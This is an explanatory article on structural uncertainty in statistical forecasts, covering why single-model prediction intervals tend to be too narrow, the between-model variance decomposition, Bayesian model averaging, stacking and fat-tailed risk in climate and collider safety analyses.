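# Structural uncertainty in prediction intervals, and whether single-model intervals understate risk

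## What a prediction interval is and what the usual one leaves out

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future value with a stated probability. For example, a forecaster might say that inflation next year will fall between 1% and 4%, with 90% probability. The point forecast is the single best guess inside the range, and the interval shows how far from it the outcome may plausibly land. Forecasters usually compute the range from one statistical model as though that model were correct, so the width doesn't reflect doubt about the model itself, which statisticians call structural uncertainty. Since the 1970s, some statisticians and economists have objected that this makes forecasts look safer than they are.

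### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A confidence interval estimates a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the long-run average of a process. A prediction interval concerns a future value, which will have its own random variation. Some textbooks call a prediction interval a confidence interval, which can cause confusion. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, a survey for working forecasters, keeps the two names separate for this reason.

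Suppose a shop has recorded its sales on 25 days. The average is 100 units and the standard deviation, which measures how much daily sales vary around the average, is 10. If daily sales vary independently around a constant average and follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 96 to 104. The 95% prediction interval for sales on one future day runs from about 79 to 121, about five times as wide. With 2,500 days of records, the confidence interval would shrink to less than half a unit on either side of the average. The prediction interval would still run from about 80 to 120, because more records don't reduce the variation in sales from day to day.

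Most prediction intervals are the point forecast plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation of the forecast error (1.96 for a 95% interval, if errors follow a bell curve). The standard deviation is the hard part to get right. Chatfield explains that the textbook formulae for it assume a true, known model with known parameters, and that forecasters then substitute estimates for the parameters.

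### Coverage and calibration

An interval's nominal coverage is its stated probability of containing the outcome. Its actual coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. A forecaster can measure actual coverage only by waiting for outcomes or by withholding some past data from the model and forecasting it. Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, gives a simple check, which is to divide each forecast error by the forecaster's stated standard deviation and see whether the results look like draws from a standard normal distribution. If errors of three and four standard deviations occur repeatedly, the intervals were too narrow.

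Anyone can make an interval narrower, so width alone is a poor measure of quality. A 95% interval that catches only 75% of outcomes misses one time in four, when its user has planned for one in twenty. Among calibrated intervals the narrower one is better, because it rules out more, but without calibration the narrower one can be worse. Chatfield describes two models that fitted the same series about equally well. The model that assumed the series wanders gave much wider intervals than the one that assumed it keeps returning to a fixed level, and Chatfield judged the wider intervals more realistic.

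Coverage is also an average, so intervals that are too wide in quiet periods and too narrow in turbulent ones may still contain 95% of outcomes overall. The 95% applies to each future value separately. If a firm publishes a 95% interval for each of the next twelve months and misses are independent, it has a 46% chance of at least one miss during the year, so one miss is not evidence of bad calibration.

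### Structure and parameters

Draper splits a model into structure and parameters. The structure is the set of assumptions about the model's form, such as which variables enter, whether a trend is straight or exponential, how one period depends on the last, and what shape the errors take. The parameters are the numbers the analyst estimates once the structure is chosen. For the shop, the structure is the assumption that daily figures vary independently around a constant average, following a bell curve, and the parameters are 100 and 10.

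Now suppose a straight line fitted to the same 25 days rises by 0.4 units a day. The standard error of that slope is about 0.27, so the slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a careful analyst could defend either the flat structure or the trend. For day 100, the flat structure still gives an interval of 79 to 121, while the trend structure gives a point forecast near 135 and a 95% interval of roughly 82 to 188. Each interval is right if its structure is right, but the flat one gives no weight to growth, and the trend one allows for a slope of zero but not for growth that levels off or speeds up.

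The example also shows that whether uncertainty is structural depends on the analyst's model. Possible growth is a structural uncertainty if the model is flat, but uncertainty about one parameter if the model includes a trend line. The width of the interval depends on whether the calculation gives that possibility any weight.

In practice, analysts use the data to choose one best structure, then proceed as if they had known it all along. In Draper's terms, they give that structure a probability of one and every rival a probability of zero. A study's design can sometimes partly justify this confidence. Random assignment in an experiment justifies some assumptions outright, though the shape of a dose-response curve usually remains uncertain. A series of past prices or sales provides no such justification. Chatfield calls it illogical to treat the chosen model as known, because analysts who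 search over a wide class of models have already admitted that they don't know the true one.

The search also leads to underestimating the noise. A model chosen for its fit fits well partly by luck, so its errors on the data used to choose it are smaller than the errors it will make later. An interval that takes its noise level from those smaller errors is too narrow even before considering whether a different model structure might be right. Faraway and Chatfield fitted neural networks to a standard series of airline data. Chatfield reports that the one-step errors on unseen data had about twice the standard deviation of the errors on the fitted data, and that the ratio was larger for the more complicated networks.

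### Five sources of forecast error

Rob Hyndman, a forecasting researcher, set out four sources of uncertainty in a post on the blog Hyndsight, *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), which the site R-bloggers republished. A fifth applies whenever the forecast rests on other quantities that someone must forecast first. For the shop they look like this:

1. Random noise: sales on a single day vary even if the shop knows everything else.
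2. Parameter estimates: 25 days of records fix the average only roughly.
3. Choice of model: a flat average, a trend and a weekly cycle may all fit the record.
4. Continuation of the past pattern: a competitor opens next door, and a model that was right for the record stops being right.
5. Scenario inputs: if the model predicts sales from the weather, a forecast for next month needs next month's weather.

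Other writers divide the list differently. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) splits the third item into uncertainty about the settings within a family of models (such as how many past values enter the equation) and uncertainty about the family itself. Draper separates scenario uncertainty from model uncertainty given the scenario, which matters a good deal for the oil price forecasts of the early 1980s. Tashman (2018), in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, warns that intervals are especially likely to be too narrow for models that depend on assumed drivers. Chatfield thinks this dependence partly explains why a model with many explanatory variables need not forecast better than one that uses only the series' own past values.

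A parametric interval covers the first two sources and leaves out the other three. Many published intervals cover less. Hyndman wrote that the usual intervals for time series generally cover only the first source. He compared two functions from a popular software package on a simulated random walk with drift, a series that moves by a fixed average step plus noise. One function left out the uncertainty in the estimated step and the other included it. The series had 50 points and the forecast ran 40 steps ahead. The variance from noise grows in proportion to the number of steps ahead, but an error in the estimated step repeats at every step, so its variance grows with the square of that number. By step 40, the interval that includes both is about 35% wider.

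However, that is a long forecast from a short series. Chatfield argues that the effect of parameter uncertainty shrinks as the series grows, matters mainly below about 50 observations, and is usually smaller than the effect of uncertainty about the model's structure. If so, an analyst who adds parameter uncertainty to a noise-only interval has often accounted for the smaller of the two effects.

An interval can be too narrow even when the analyst chose the right equation, because outliers, recording errors and skewed error distributions also cause outcomes to fall outside it. Draper would count a wrong error distribution as structural, but it needs a different fix from a wrong trend. The fourth source is the hardest to handle. When conditions change, as they did for many economic series after the 1973 oil crisis, several models fitted to the same history can all fail at once, and Chatfield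 doubts that any method of computing intervals will succeed in such cases.

### Where the complaint came from

Edward Leamer noticed the problem as a graduate student in economics at the University of Michigan in the late 1960s. He recalls in *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?* that the faculty built a model of the economy in the basement by searching the data for an equation that worked, while on the top floor the same people taught a theory that assumes the equation is known before the data are seen. His book *Specification Searches* (1978) took its title from the work in the basement. Leamer says standard errors lose their meaning "well before you get to your 100th trial model".

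Hodges (1987), in *Uncertainty, Policy Analysis and Statistics*, called the missing item structural uncertainty and distinguished it from variation within a given structure and from uncertainty in carrying out the techniques. Hodges observed that no school of statistics had a system of accounting for all three, and argued that this biased policy deliberations. Also in 1987, Draper, Hodges, Leamer, Carl Morris and Donald Rubin wrote a research proposal, *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, which the RAND Corporation published as a note. They wanted to carry uncertainty about the model through to the final decision, so that decision-makers could judge how much to hedge.

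The best-known phrase in this literature, "quiet scandal in the statistical community", originally had a narrower meaning than its later use suggests. Breiman (1992), in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, was describing analysts who let a program pick a handful of variables for a regression and then reported the usual measures of fit as if no picking had occurred. Breiman repeated an example in which none of the candidate variables had any real effect. A standard selection criterion still kept about 16% of them, and its average estimate of the model's squared error was negative, which is impossible for a squared error. This work was not about forecast intervals as such, but the same mechanism applies to them.

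*Inferactive data analysis* (2017), which dates the phrase to 2001, treats it as a criticism of data snooping in general and presents selective inference as part of the response. Selective inference adjusts tests and intervals to account for the analyst having used the data to choose the question. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) develops one such theory, noting that most statistical methods tacitly assume the choice was made before anyone saw the data. These adjustments correct statements made within the chosen model, but they don't show how much a rejected model's prediction for next year would have differed.

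Chatfield brought the argument to forecasting, beginning with *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (1993), which explained why intervals in practice contain too few outcomes. *Model uncertainty and forecast accuracy* (1996) argued that time-series analysts build their models by trial and revision on the same series they want to forecast, then compute the properties of the forecasts as if they had known the model from the start.

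### Three separate claims

Someone can accept that these intervals are too narrow and still doubt that they understate risk, or accept both claims and still doubt that decision-makers should see the full structural spread. It is easy to assume that each claim implies the next.

The claim that single-model intervals are too narrow is about how often outcomes fall inside them. Mathematics can show when leaving out a source of error must reduce the stated variance, and simulations can show the effect when the true process is known, but measuring the shortfall in practice requires counting real outcomes. The claim can also fail in a particular case, because an analyst who overestimates the noise may get a wide enough interval by accident. Draper says only that ignoring structural uncertainty "may lead to miscalibrated uncertainty assessments", and that the error, when it occurs, will often be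 an understatement.

Whether a narrow interval understates risk depends on who bears the loss and whether it comes from outcomes above or below the interval. If the shop stocks 121 units for day 100, its chance of running out is 2.5% under the flat structure and about 70% under the trend structure. The chance of selling fewer than 79 units is nearly the same under both, and if anything slightly lower under the trend. A shop that fears running out therefore badly misjudges its risk by trusting the flat interval, while one that fears only unsold stock loses nothing. So a finding of poor coverage needs to be accompanied by where the missing outcomes fall, what they cost, and whether the user already keeps a safety margin for other reasons.

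What to show a decision-maker is a third, separate question. Chatfield argued for years that the usual intervals are too narrow, yet he still preferred to compute them by the usual formula, at 90% or 80% instead of 95%, and to spell out the assumptions for the user. He thought that intervals wide enough to catch 95% of outcomes could be too wide to be of much practical use, and that more elaborate methods were not necessarily worth the effort. Draper implicitly disagrees, since his programme folds structural doubt into a single distribution. Settling the disagreement would take evidence about whether readers understand the wider interval and make better decisions with it, which coverage statistics do not provide.

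## Why an interval built on one model is too narrow: the mathematics

An algebraic identity shows when an analyst who ignores uncertainty about the model's structure will necessarily understate the variance of a forecast. People disagree about what to put into the identity and what a larger variance means for someone who has to act, but not about the identity itself.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose an analyst has several models of one quantity, y. Model i has a central forecast mᵢ and a variance vᵢ, which covers noise and parameter uncertainty, as a parametric interval does. The analyst gives model i a weight wᵢ, the probability that it is the right model, and the weights sum to one. The combined central forecast m is the weighted average of the mᵢ.

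If model i is right, the distance from m to the outcome has two parts:

y − m = (y − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m)

The first part is model i's ordinary forecast error. The second is the fixed gap between its central forecast and the combined one. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the next step is to square both sides and average. The cross term disappears, because model i's errors average zero if model i is right. Averaging over the models then gives:

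total variance = Σ wᵢvᵢ + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)²

The first sum is the within-structure variance and the second is the between-structure variance. Draper suggests using the split as a "model uncertainty audit" of a forecast.

An analyst who picks one model gives it a weight of one. The combined forecast is then that model's own forecast, so the second sum is zero. But if two models with positive weight have different central forecasts, the second sum is positive, and leaving it out understates the variance.

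A single-model interval can also be too wide. The total variance is at least the weighted average of the models' variances, but it can be smaller than the variance of an individual model. Suppose two models both forecast 100, one with a standard deviation of 10 and a weight of 0.9, the other with a standard deviation of 30 and a weight of 0.1. The total variance is 180, a standard deviation of about 13, so using the second model alone would overstate the spread by more than double. Choosing models by their fit makes this mistake less likely, because it favours models with small errors.

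### Three models of one quantity

The table applies the formula to three models, A, B and C, each with bell-curve errors.

| Model | Weight | Mean | Standard deviation | Within-structure part | Between-structure part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 128 |
| B | 0.3 | 120 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| C | 0.2 | 150 | 15 | 45 | 231 |
| Combined | 1.0 | 116 | 22 | 125 | 364 |

The total variance is 125 + 364 = 489, and about three quarters of it comes from differences between the models. C is the least probable model but contributes the most, because the formula squares its distance from the centre.

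An analyst who picks A, the most probable model, reports a 90% interval from about 84 to 116. The 90% interval from the combined distribution is about 87 to 160. If the weights are right, A's interval has only about a 56% chance of containing the outcome. The chance of an outcome above 140 is about 3 in 100,000 under A and about 16% under the combination.

However, the lower end of the interval rose from 84 to 87. A has the lowest central forecast of the three, so giving B and C half the weight between them makes low outcomes less likely. The chance of falling below A's lower limit drops from 5% to about 2.5%. Someone who loses money only when the quantity is low would have overestimated the risk by trusting A.

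An analyst who wants equal risk at both ends of the new interval also needs the whole predictive distribution, not just its variance. Taking 116 plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations gives 80 to 152. That range contains about 90% of outcomes, but nearly 9% fall above it and only 1% below.

### Scenarios, models and noise

If the models depend on a scenario, such as fast or slow economic growth, the analyst can apply the same identity twice, splitting the variance first by scenario and then by model within each scenario. Draper's version for oil prices has three terms: the variance between scenarios, the average variance between models within a scenario, and the average variance that remains once the scenario and model are known.

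For example, suppose A and B describe a slow-growth scenario and C a fast-growth one. The slow scenario has a weight of 0.8 and a central forecast of 107.5. The total variance is still 489, of which the difference between scenarios accounts for 289, the choice between A and B for 75, and noise and parameter uncertainty for 125. An analyst who compared models only within the slow scenario would get a variance of 194, and might well believe they had accounted for model uncertainty.

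Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, show that the total variance in such a split stays the same however the analyst orders or groups the layers, provided that the models, weights and data are fixed. The sizes of the separate terms can change.

Suppose an analyst runs a linear model and an exponential model under two scenarios, and the four combinations are equally likely. Three of them forecast 100, and the exponential model under fast growth forecasts 140. The variance of the forecasts is 300. If the analyst splits the variance by scenario first, the scenario averages are 100 and 120, so scenarios account for 100 of the variance and models for the other 200. Splitting by model first reverses these shares. The scenarios' share is therefore one third or two thirds, depending on the order, and a claim that "40% of the uncertainty comes from the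 scenario" means little unless the analyst states the order.

Dustin and Clarke suggest dropping a layer whose term is close to zero. The term can be that small because one option has nearly all the weight, or because the options lead to the same forecast. The second case calls for care because the forecasts may match only on average. A layer that comes first in the order can matter a great deal for each model below it and still score zero if its effects cancel across those models.

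The conserved total also depends on the list of models. Dustin and Clarke treat an added layer as a new model with a new total. When they extended Draper's list for the space shuttle from 6 models to 24, the variance more than doubled.

### What more data can settle

As with the shop's sales records, more data make the parameter estimates more precise but don't reduce the noise. Draper notes that the variance from parameter uncertainty generally shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations.

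More data can also reduce structural uncertainty, by moving weight towards the models that fit better, but it can reduce some kinds much faster than others. Dustin and Clarke simulated one process with ten candidate explanatory variables, six of which had no effect. As the sample grew, uncertainty about which variables to include fell quickly. Uncertainty about the shape of the curve linking the variables to the outcome soon levelled off, so its share of the shrinking total rose.

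Data can barely distinguish between two models that make nearly the same predictions wherever there are data. Suppose a quantity rises from 100 to 120 over ten years. A straight line and an exponential curve through those two points differ by less than half a unit throughout those years, but in year 100 the line reaches 300 and the exponential reaches 619. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 10, an analyst would need more than 20,000 readings from the ten years to detect the bend at two standard errors. With only 1,000 readings, fitting a straight line gives an estimate of the average level in year 100 with a standard error of about 10. An interval that reflects only this standard error would look precise, even though the readings hadn't settled the choice of curve, which changes the year-100 level by 319, about thirty times the standard error.

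Draper found this pattern in the shuttle data, where most of the candidate curves were almost identical at the temperatures of past launches but far apart at the much colder temperature forecast for Challenger's launch. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman made a similar complaint about the damage functions that climate economists use to convert warming into economic loss. Almost any function can fit the losses a modeller assumes for mild warming, but these functions give enormously different losses for extreme warming.

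### From a wider spread to a larger loss

A wider spread raises expected loss when the loss is convex, meaning that each further unit in the harmful direction adds at least as much loss as the one before, and at some point adds more. Moving probability outward in both directions then adds more loss on the bad side than it removes on the good side. If the loss is the squared distance between the outcome and a plan, the expected loss is the variance plus the squared distance between the mean and the plan. Including the between-structure variance in the three-model example therefore raises the expected loss by 364.

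Suppose a flood barrier holds up to 140, and each unit above that causes one unit of damage. With a bell curve centred on 116 and only the within-structure variance of 125, expected damage is about 0.06 units. Under the full combination, with the same central forecast to isolate the effect of spread, it is about 2.5 units, roughly forty times as much.

If loss is instead proportional to the outcome, expected loss depends only on the mean. If the loss is a fixed fine for any outcome above 110, the wider distribution is better because it lowers the chance of paying from about 70% to 53%. This loss is not convex, since the fine is the same for an outcome of 160 as for one of 111.

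A larger expected loss also need not change the decision. Under squared loss, the best plan is the mean whatever the variance, so a planner who learns that only the spread has grown faces more risk but should keep the same plan. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, calls such cases "tail irrelevance". In the three-model example, structural doubt would still change the plan, because it also moves the mean from 100 to 116.

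### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The same averaging applies to the probability of a single event, and there the correction can be far larger. A's figure of 3 in 100,000 for an outcome above 140 hardly affects the combined 16%, nearly all of which comes from C. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this reasoning to scientific risk assessments. In their case, the alternative to the chosen model is that the assessment contains a serious mistake:

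P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds about one in a million to the overall probability. The overall probability is then about a thousand times the report's figure.

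Mistakes at that rate are plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and they add that many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors also occur when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7.

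The correction raises the probability only because the starting figure is so small that almost any alternative is larger. It would lower a probability close to one and hardly change a probability of 10%. The argument therefore matters little for the ends of a 90% interval, but a great deal for the tiny probabilities that people sometimes read off the far tail of the same model.

Ord and colleagues look most closely at the risk that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put one version of this risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. For the Large Hadron Collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano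 spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Even if the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each one in a billion, the second term would be 10⁻¹⁸, so much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰ that the calculated figure would make no practical difference to the answer.

The weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues accept is the hardest term to estimate. They calculate that if society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, this term would have to be below 0.15%. They doubt that anyone could justify such a low figure without a substantive argument. But a flawed argument can still reach the right conclusion, as their own best example shows. Five years after the New York collider started running, Max Tegmark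 and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case had overlooked a selection effect, since nobody would be left to observe a destroyed planet. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound.

Ord and colleagues also address the worry that some doubt always remains. Independent arguments reduce it, since all of them would have to fail together. A later report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider first argued that the black holes would evaporate, then that any stable ones would be unlikely to shed their electric charge, and finally that dense stars could not have survived as long as they have if such black holes were dangerous. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to themselves. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

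### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about the spread of a distribution can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. He calls this structural uncertainty, although in Draper's terms the spread is a parameter.

An analyst who estimates a bell curve's unknown standard deviation from data, starting from a suitably vague prior, gets a predictive distribution called Student's t. Its middle looks much like a bell curve, and with nine degrees of freedom, roughly what ten observations provide, its 90% interval is only about 11% wider. But the chance of landing more than five units of scale above the centre is about 1 in 2,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for the bell curve. The t distribution has a fat tail, meaning that its probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially. More observations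 push the difference further into the tail but never remove it, because finite data contain few extreme events to learn from.

Next, Weitzman lets this distribution describe the logarithm of future consumption. In a standard economic model, the value of one extra unit of consumption grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls. The probability of such low consumption falls more slowly, as a power. The probability-weighted value therefore keeps growing further into the tail, and its total is infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it would mean society should give up almost all its income for a small reduction in the risk of disaster.

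Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He got these figures by roughly combining 22 studies and adding an allowance for further feedbacks, and he described them as extremely crude.

The main reply is that an extra unit of consumption can be very valuable, but not infinitely so. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions of warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 0.7% under the thin-tailed distribution and 4% under the fat-tailed one. With no limit on the value of extra consumption, its expected value is 13 times today's under the thin tail and infinite under the fat tail. If the value stops rising once warming reaches 5°C, Pindyck's formulas give about 10 times today's value for the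 thin tail and 8 times for the fat one. The thin-tailed distribution then justifies more spending on prevention, because it gives more probability to moderately bad outcomes.

Nordhaus adds that the theorem requires very fat tails as well as unlimited losses. In his simplified version, a tail exponent of 3 (a higher exponent means a thinner tail) produces an infinite value only if risk aversion is at least 4, which he considers higher than normal. He estimated an exponent of about 4.2 from severe declines in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. But his estimate for the most extreme declines was about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. That would lower the threshold to about 3.4, which is within Pindyck's range of 1.5 to 4 for estimates of risk aversion.

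Weitzman had expected the objection about infinity, and replied that a cap replaces it with a large finite number that depends heavily on where the analyst puts the cap. Pindyck's formulas support him. Moving the cap from 5°C to 15°C raises the answer from about 8 to 17 under the fat tail, but only from about 10 to 13 under the thin one. A cap therefore removes the infinite result but not the sensitivity to assumptions about extreme outcomes. Quiggin (2017) found that most of the social cost of carbon dioxide emissions comes from the upper tail of climate sensitivity, even without fat tails, unlimited losses or events with a probability of 1% or less.

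Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about how to combine the 22 studies. Weitzman averaged their upper 5% points. Nordhaus objected that the full distributions should be combined first, and that independent studies of one quantity should together locate it more precisely than each does alone. Weitzman replied that the studies were better seen as different models than as repeated measurements within one model. Adding studies narrows the interval if Nordhaus is right, but if Weitzman is right, the disagreement among the studies belongs in the between-structure variance. Draper makes the related point that a combined forecast is less uncertain than its inputs only if none of the inputs is biased.

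### Limits of the formula

When models agree, the between-structure variance is small, so omitting it makes a single-model interval only slightly narrower. But models can agree because they share a mistake. If models A, B and C all assumed that a trade route would stay open, their forecasts might coincide, and the formula would then add no variance for the risk that the route closes.

Allowing for more structures can even reduce uncertainty. Draper's example is Charles Darwin's comparison of the heights of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants. Ronald Fisher analysed the differences by assuming that the errors followed a bell curve. George Box and George Tiao later allowed a range of error shapes that included the bell curve, and Draper notes that this broader model can leave less uncertainty about the average difference than Fisher's. This is consistent with the formula because some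 of the added shapes may give a more precise estimate of the average difference than the bell curve does, for instance by giving outliers less weight. The within-structure variance can then fall by more than the between-structure variance adds.

A harder problem is that the weights sum to one, as though the list contained every possible model. A model missing from the list has a weight of zero, and no amount of data can raise it. Listing every model isn't feasible either. Draper points out that for just ten yes-or-no observations, describing every possible model takes more than 1,000 dimensions. That number roughly doubles with each further observation, so data can't accumulate fast enough to choose among all the models.

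Draper sees no general way to decide how much probability to reserve for "other", or which outcomes it should cover. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose the analyst in the three-model example adds a fourth model with a mean of 200, a standard deviation of 20 and a weight of 0.05, and scales down the other weights so that the total stays at 1. The total variance rises from 489 to about 820, and the upper end of the 90% interval moves from 160 to about 177.

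## Methods for building structural uncertainty into an interval

Model averaging, continuous expansion and model discrepancy terms require the analyst to describe how the chosen model might be wrong. Conformal prediction and intervals built from past forecast errors instead use the model's past errors, without requiring the analyst to identify their causes. All five methods can reflect noise and parameter uncertainty, but they differ in how they handle the other three sources of forecast error.

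| Method | Choice of model | Change in the past pattern | Scenario inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model averaging | Listed models only | Only if a listed model includes it | Only if the scenarios are on the list |
| Continuous expansion | Departures within the wider family | Only if the family allows drift | Only if the family includes them |
| Model discrepancy | Yes, near the data | No | No |
| Past forecast errors | Yes, on average | Only as often as in the record | Only if past forecasts also had to forecast the inputs |
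| Conformal prediction | Yes, on average | Partly, with reweighting | Only if past forecasts also had to forecast the inputs |

### Bayesian model averaging

The variance formula takes the models' weights as given. Bayesian model averaging supplies them by treating the structure as one more unknown:

1. List the candidate structures and give each a prior probability, which is a judgement of its plausibility before seeing the data.
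2. Fit each structure and compute its predictive distribution for the future value.
3. Compute each structure's marginal likelihood. This is the probability it gave to the observed data, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand.
4. Multiply each prior probability by the marginal likelihood, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. These are the posterior weights.
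5. Mix the predictive distributions in proportion to the weights, and read the interval off the mixture.

Draper thinks the first step leaves the most room for later regret, since the others are essentially technical. The marginal likelihood is often hard to compute, so many analysts approximate it with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood of the data at the best-fitting parameter values. A structure's weight is roughly proportional to its prior probability times exp(−BIC/2), so an extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to offset the penalty that BIC adds for it.

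For the shop's 25 days of sales, the trend fits slightly better than the flat average but has one more parameter, so its BIC is about 0.95 higher. With equal prior probabilities, the flat structure gets a weight of 62% and the trend 38%. The combined 95% interval for day 100 runs from about 79 to 175. If the shop stocks 121 units, it has a 28% chance of running out, compared with 2.5% under the flat structure alone and 70% under the trend alone.

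These figures depend on choices that the data don't settle. If the owner had initially given the trend a probability of only 20%, its final weight would be 13% and the chance of running out would be 12%. Draper's version of the approximation keeps a term that the usual BIC drops, and using it would raise the trend's weight to 61% and the chance of running out to 44%. Several statisticians who discussed Draper's paper preferred the usual version or questioned whether the extra term improved accuracy.

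The prior on each model's parameters also affects how much weight the model receives. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, describe a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1, with a bell-curve prior that has a standard deviation of 10. Widening the prior to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the estimate, because all three priors are nearly flat over that range, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. An analyst could therefore shift most of the weight to another model by widening a prior in a way that looks harmless.

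John Tukey also objected, in the discussion of Draper's paper, that a combined interval could shrink just because someone had listed more models with narrow intervals. If all the acceptable models have equal weight, one with a wide interval gets a quarter of the total alongside three narrow ones, but only a thirteenth alongside twelve. Draper replied that the analyst should drop near-duplicates or make them share one prior probability. For the same reason, he recommends adding plausible structures whose forecasts differ substantially from those already on the list.

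### When the weights pile onto one wrong model

Model averaging assumes that one of the listed structures is right. Suppose that models A and B are both wrong, but that A typically gives each new observation 1.05 times the probability that B does. If the two start with equal weight, these ratios multiply to odds of about 130 to 1 in favour of A after 100 observations, and about 17,000 to 1 after 200. B's weight and the between-structure variance are then both close to zero, even though A is as wrong as it was at the start.

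In the discussion of Draper's paper, David Spiegelhalter cited Robert Berk's 1966 result that, as data accumulate, the weight generally ends up on the listed model closest to the true process, whether or not the list contains that process. Michael Lavine pointed out that, for the space shuttle, enough launches in warm weather would settle the weights on the curve that fits warm launches best. The stated uncertainty about a freezing launch would then fall to zero, even though nobody had learned anything about freezing launches.

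Spiegelhalter suggested, and Draper agreed, that the list of candidate models should become finer as the sample grows. A few distinct models may be enough for a small sample, but a large one needs many closely spaced alternatives. A finer list makes it harder for a single model to take all the weight by accident, but it doesn't help if all the models share the same mistake.

### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combination predicts, so it doesn't need to assume that any model is right. The analyst removes one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability density each model gives to the missing value. After repeating this for every observation, the analyst chooses the weights that maximise

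Σᵢ log [ Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | the other observations, model k) ]

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The idea dates from 1992, but early versions mostly combined point forecasts. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions, which an interval requires.

Suppose demand is near 100 on 55% of days and near 120 on the other 45%, and nothing indicates in advance which it will be. Model A always forecasts 100, model B always forecasts 120, and both assume a standard deviation of 3. Bayesian model averaging soon puts all the weight on A, whose interval misses nearly half the outcomes. Stacking gives A about 55% of the weight and B about 45%, because the mixture predicts better than either model alone.

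Stacking weights are not probabilities that a model is true, and stacking can still give one model all the weight if no mixture predicts better. It also tests the models only on cases like those in the record. If a straight line and an exponential curve agree over the past ten years, leaving out one observation at a time provides almost no information about how to weight them for year 100.

Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, showed that stacking approaches the best Bayesian decision in large samples when a true model exists but is too complex to write down or use. But their justification doesn't extend to cases where nobody can specify the true model at all, as is often the case in economic forecasting.

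Averaging can put nearly all the weight on one model even when there is little data. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 candidate statistical models for each of three tasks. The tasks were to predict US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires, each using data from 20 counties. Averaging put at least 99.8% of the weight on one model in every task. Stacking split the weight between two models, 76% to 24% for hurricanes, 59% to 41% for floods and 67% to 33% for wildfires. For hurricanes, the model with nearly all the weight under averaging got almost none under stacking.

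However, the two methods predicted losses in ten other counties about equally well. The experiment therefore shows that averaging can hide how many models remain plausible, but not that spreading the weight across them improves forecasts. Bhide and colleagues did not measure how often the intervals contained the outcome.

### Continuous expansion

A list of separate models leaves gaps between them. Continuous expansion instead places the chosen model inside a wider family, with a new parameter that measures the departure from it. For the shop, the flat structure is a trend with a slope of zero, so instead of weighing "flat" against "trend", an analyst could keep the slope in the model and use a prior that favours values near zero. Structural doubt then becomes uncertainty about a parameter, which standard methods can handle. Draper prefers this approach when it is feasible, as do Yao and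 colleagues, though building a sensible family can take a lot of work.

A common example is the random-effects model, which combines several studies of the same quantity. If study i reports a measurement xᵢⱼ, the model is

xᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the true value, bᵢ is the bias of study i, and eᵢⱼ is ordinary measurement error. The simpler fixed-effects model sets every bias to zero.

Suppose ten laboratories measure a physical constant, each with a standard error of 2, and their biases have a standard deviation of 5. An analyst who ignores the biases would calculate a standard error of 0.6 for the average. Including the biases raises that standard error to 1.7, and raises the standard deviation for predicting an eleventh laboratory's result from 2.1 to 5.6.

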